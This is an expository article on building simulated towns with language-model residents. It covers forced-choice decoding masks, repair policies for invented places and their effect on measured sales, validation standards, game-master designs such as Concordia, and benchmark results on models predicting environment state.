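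Finally, the mask forces a choice even when nothing on the list is suitable. The household model that turned on a shower because there was no washing machine did so without a mask, but a mask would force such substitutions, and the output would look like an ordinary choice. The code can detect some of these cases by recording Z_t. In the dinner example, Z_t is only 0.1 after "The" because the mask has removed 90% of the model's next-token probability.

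### Allowing "none of these"

The simplest remedy for a forced choice is to add "none of these" to the permitted values. The resident can then reject every place on the list, and the code can respond with a meal at home, a new plan for the evening or a skipped dinner. The extra value also lets the model continue when every restaurant is closed and the code has removed them all from the list. Without it, no token would be permitted. Nguyen and colleagues' proof explicitly assumes that this never happens.

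A mask can permit the answer "none of these", but it doesn't make the model more likely to choose it, so the prompt also has to explain the option. In a robot experiment by Yeke and colleagues, models abstained far more often once the prompt called abstaining a valid response, which suggests that an explanation can have a large effect.

Token-by-token masking can also keep the model from choosing "None of these". Suppose "None" has a 10% chance of being the first token, "The" has 54% and "Local" has 36%, with the same continuations as before. Without the mask, the model would start with "The" and go on to name the bistro in about 49% of all cases. With the mask, "None of these" is no longer possible after "The", so all those residents go to the coffee shop.

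Checking whether any listed place suits the plan before choosing one should avoid most of this problem. The schema can begin with a yes-or-no field for whether a suitable place is listed, and the program can request a target only if the answer is "yes". The model then has to address a mismatch before it commits to the first word of a name. No builder of a simulated town has reported testing this arrangement.

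The model could also choose "none of these" too often. If it did so whenever a place was less than ideal, residents would stay at home and every shop's sales would fall. A builder can test for this before the simulation starts, using some situations in which a listed place clearly fits and others in which none does. If many residents in a real run reject every restaurant at dinner time, the builder may want to add a bistro to the map before the next experiment.

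## Effects on what a simulation measures

Any way a program handles a dinner planned at an invented bistro affects the sales figures. Suppose the residents of a town plan 100 equally priced dinners, with 40 at a chicken shop, 50 at a diner and 10 at a bistro that doesn't exist. The table gives each restaurant's share of sales under four repair policies.

| What the code does with the ten bistro dinners | Chicken shop | Diner | Bistro |
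| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops them | 44.4% | 55.6% | – |
| Sends them to the diner | 40% | 60% | – |
| Sends them to the chicken shop | 50% | 50% | – |
| Adds the bistro to the town | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The result of retrying depends on the model's second choice. If the ten residents split between the two real places in the same proportion as everyone else, the chicken shop gets 44.4%, but the wording of the error message could bias their choice.

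The chicken shop's share stays between 40% and 50% no matter how the code handles the ten dinners. In general, if a fraction c of the plans name the chicken shop and a fraction x name places that don't exist, the shop's share of sales lies between c and c + x. The choice of repair policy can therefore change that share by at most x.

### The discount in the consumer town

Chu and colleagues report that the chicken shop's market share, apparently a share of revenue, rose from 30% on the first day to 41% on the third, during the discount, while the diner's fell from 62% to 48%. In the example above, dropping the bistro dinners instead of sending them to the diner makes a difference of 4.4 points, two fifths of the chicken shop's 11-point rise. Chu and colleagues don't report how many plans were invalid, so readers can't tell how much the handling of those plans affected the result.

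A constant rate of invention would have little effect on the comparison between days. If 10% of plans were invalid on both days and the code dropped them, sales shares of 30% and 41% would correspond to 27% and 36.9% of all plans, which is still a clear rise. A rate that changes during the discount would be more misleading. If residents invented nothing on the first day and a lot on the third, dropping the invalid plans would raise the chicken shop's share even if no more residents wanted chicken.

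To produce the whole rise this way, about 27% of the third day's plans would have to be invalid, and the builders would probably have noticed so many missed meals. Replacing the invented names with real ones could produce the same rise with fewer invalid plans. The chicken shop is at the center of the map, with the coffee shop and the diner three units away on opposite sides, so a program that picked the nearest restaurant would often pick the chicken shop. If it always picked the chicken shop, only 11% of the plans would have to be invalid.

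Chance could also explain part of the rise. Eleven residents eat at most 33 main meals a day, so 11 percentage points is three or four meals. On the fifth and sixth days, after the discount, the chicken shop's share varied between 17% and 37%.

Chu and colleagues also conclude that the discount moved customers between restaurants without increasing total spending, which ranged from $276 to $471 a day. Every dropped meal lowers that total, so this conclusion also depends on the missing count of dropped meals.

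### What a study should record

A study should report its rate of invalid actions, its policy for repairing them, and its main result under a second repair policy. It should break the rate down by experimental condition, because a difference in the rate between conditions can look like an effect of the treatment, such as a discount. It should also break the rate down by model, since some models follow the same prompt less reliably than others.

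How often each agent invents places matters too. Chu and colleagues studied a discount partly because consumer research shows that some people respond to deals more strongly than others. Residents who like trying new things may both invent more restaurants and respond more to a discount. Dropping meals at invented restaurants would then remove many of the customers the study is about.

In the poker simulator from *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), if a model requests an illegal action, the code makes it call (match the current bet) if it can, and fold otherwise. This default could matter in a study of risk-taking, because turning an illegal raise into a call makes a player look more cautious. The code retries only responses it can't use, such as one with no action in it, and stops with an error after 60 attempts. The simulator keeps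 most of the records needed to measure this effect. For each decision, it stores the prompt, the raw response, the requested action and every retry, so a researcher can count the replaced actions and see which way they shift the result.

Recalculating the sales from such a log gives only a rough idea of what a second policy would do in a simulated town, because a resident who gets dinner has more energy and less money the next day. A proper comparison requires running the town again several times under each policy. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of polarization among simulated people, shows how to report such results. It gives every result as a mean over several runs with a standard deviation, and comes with a ledger that lists the file, column and calculation behind each number in the article.

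### What counts as evidence that a simulation is faithful

A complete log shows how a simulation produced a result, but not whether real customers would behave the same way. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that simulated social behavior with language models. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such judgments as their main evidence. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers often mistake evidence about individual agents for evidence about the whole simulation.

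Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for testing a simulation. The test should concern the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to explain. The evidence should come from data about people or from preregistered experiments. The results should hold over multiple runs and, where feasible, when key settings change.

Chu and colleagues support their simulation by citing classic marketing research, which found that temporary sales shift market share without expanding total demand. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a match with a well-known pattern is weak evidence, because the model may simply be reproducing descriptions of the pattern from its training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a check for this that tests whether the model can name the phenomenon under study and explain how it works. The principles also require direct comparison with real-world data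 or established empirical benchmarks for any claim that agents replicate human behavior. For the consumer town, the comparison could use a real shop's sales before and during a discount, preferably sales too recent to be in the model's training data.

A simulation can match people's overall behavior even when its agents' individual decisions are unrealistic. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where players are tempted to exploit each other although all of them do better by cooperating. The best-fitting of nine models, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later leveling off. But the simulated players were too much alike. With players arranged on a regular grid, the standard deviation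 of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 for the simulated players, compared with 0.170 for people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random. The overall curve kept its shape, and on an irregular network its correlation with the human curve rose from 0.62 to 0.74. If a fifth of the decisions can be random without ruining the match with human results, a repair policy that determines a tenth of them could easily go unnoticed in a town's total sales.

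In other cases, a minor design choice changes the totals a lot. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the same game, with 30 runs per condition. They described the agents' character either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. The list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points but changed DeepSeek-V3.2's by only about one point. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had little effect on GPT-5.2, so it is hard to predict which choices will matter.

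Ye and colleagues therefore argue that a study that only suggests hypotheses needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that advises on policy needs the most. A repair policy is one of the choices to test. If the discount raised the chicken shop's share when the code dropped invalid dinners but not when it sent them to the diner, Ye and colleagues would call the finding "implementation-sensitive", and a shop owner shouldn't rely on it.

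### The case for letting residents invent places

A researcher could treat the invented bistro as a finding as well as an error. Researchers use language models in simulations partly because the models produce behavior nobody programmed. A simulated town that accepts only listed places can be used to measure how residents divide their dinners among those places, but not to measure demand for anything else. If residents plan one dinner in ten at a quiet place near a friend's apartment, someone deciding whether to open a restaurant would want to know. If the code sends those residents to the diner instead, they are recorded as satisfied diner customers. The planned smoothie could also be a finding, since a coffee shop might do well to sell smoothies.

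The main objection is that an invented bistro may reflect the model's training more than the resident's wishes. A builder could test this by adding a bistro to the map and rerunning the simulation. If residents go there and stop inventing restaurants, the first run probably revealed a gap in the town. If they keep inventing new ones at the same rate, the names more likely come from the model's training. Real demand should also vary with factors such as a resident's income and the distance to the nearest restaurant.

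### How a game master keeps track of the world

Some simulations are built to accept invented places and actions. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced one software library for this, Concordia, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Concordia borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player describes the world and decides what happens when the others act. In Concordia, a language model fills this role with help from ordinary code.

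An agent describes its intended action in plain English, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master decides the outcome and writes an event statement, such as "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle". It adds the statement to its own memory, works out any further consequences, and sends an observation to each agent who would have noticed the event.

In the notation of Vezhnevets and colleagues, the event is a sample from a language model:

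e_t ~ p(· | f(z_t), a_t)

Here a_t is the action the agent attempted, z_t is the game master's current description of the world, and f turns that description into a prompt. The outcome is therefore random in the same way as the agent's own choice, and a game master could let a resident into the bistro in one run and rule that it doesn't exist in another.

The shared record consists of the game master's memory of event statements and a set of "grounded variables" that the experimenter defines, such as each agent's money, possessions or votes. The game master updates these variables, checks that they are valid, and tells an agent when an action breaks their rules. Code can do some of this, such as tracking the calories an agent has eaten. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes the same division of labor for an experiment on how simulated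 people earn a living.

Suppose the game master decides that Alex finds a table at the new bistro. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, so when Sophie sets out for the bistro the next evening, the game master can describe the same place. Unlike a memory in one resident's prompt, this record applies to everyone. But the game master retrieves only some of its memories at a time, so it might miss this one and give the bistro a different location or menu. An experimenter who cares about prices and sales would do better to store them as grounded variables.

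Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe a later version in which a designer can set how closely the game master follows rules written in code, from complete freedom to tight control. They distinguish users who want to compare AI systems fairly, tell a good story or model real social life. A storyteller may welcome a bistro that the game master invents mid-story. Fair comparisons and experiments that test the effect of a discount both need consistent starting conditions and reproducible results.

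### Models in the role of the environment

A permissive world depends on the game master keeping accurate records. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can work out what an action does to the state of an environment. It used 400 actions from 167 simulated software systems, such as tools for managing tasks or investments. For each action, a model received the complete state beforehand, the action and the code that carries it out. It then had to predict the system's return message and every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

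Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the final state correctly in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. Almost all of the errors came from actions that changed the state. The models predicted 10% to 23% of those cases correctly, compared with 99% to 100% of cases where nothing changed.

| Changes to the state | Correct final state, lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- |
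| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery at the bottom of the table comes mainly from repetitive actions, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Buying dinner in the consumer town changes at least the resident's money and energy, the shop's sales and the log, so it makes about four changes of different kinds.

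The scoring was strict, and a simulated town would probably get better results. One wrong field made the whole state wrong, even if the field held something a model can't predict, such as the exact time the code ran. Fields like that appeared in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped, with overall scores of 39.0% to 43.5%. Stronger models have come out since, and Liu and colleagues trained a small model that reached 45.3%.

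In some of the errors, the models invented rules or content. One action submitted three wildlife sightings, which the real code accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. The code contained neither rule. Another action requested an analysis of one stock, Toyota, and DeepSeek-V3.2 added a complete analysis of Sony. A game master that made similar errors could turn residents away from an existing diner because of a dress code it had invented, or record sales at a shop that nobody had mentioned.

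Errors in the simulation's state are hard to notice from inside the simulation because the message can still be right. For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the wrong final states with three or more changes came with exactly the right message. With such an error in a simulated town, a resident would read that dinner was paid for, but the shop's sales would stay the same.

Checking the format of the game master's answers doesn't solve this. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a system in which a language model simulates web services. Code checks that each response has the documented structure and requests another if it doesn't. A second model judges the content, but only for requests that read information. The system's designers left out requests that change something because they considered the structure check sufficient and the extra cost too high. The results of Liu and colleagues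 suggest that changes to the state need more than a structure check.

### When to use a fixed map and when to let the world grow

A fixed map suits a study that measures an effect, such as that of a discount on chicken, because the two versions of the town should differ only in price. If a game master opens a bistro in only one version, the chicken shop there faces an extra competitor. The measurement also depends on correct accounts, which ordinary code keeps far more reliably than the models in *EnvSimBench* did.

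A permissive world suits exploration, which aims to find out what residents might want or do. A strange result does little harm there, because someone will investigate it before acting on it. In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (2025), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues consider language-model simulations better suited to exploring ideas, generating hypotheses and interactive training than to confirming a theory. They recommend combining the models with established rule-based simulation software. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues likewise accept weaker evidence when a simulation only guides further research than when it guides real decisions.

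A builder can also use the two designs in sequence. In a first set of runs, a game master accepts whatever the residents propose, and the program records every place and product they ask for. The builder then decides which to include, sets their locations, menus and prices, and fixes the map for the later runs. If the residents kept asking for a bistro, the town would have one in the runs with the discount and in those without it.
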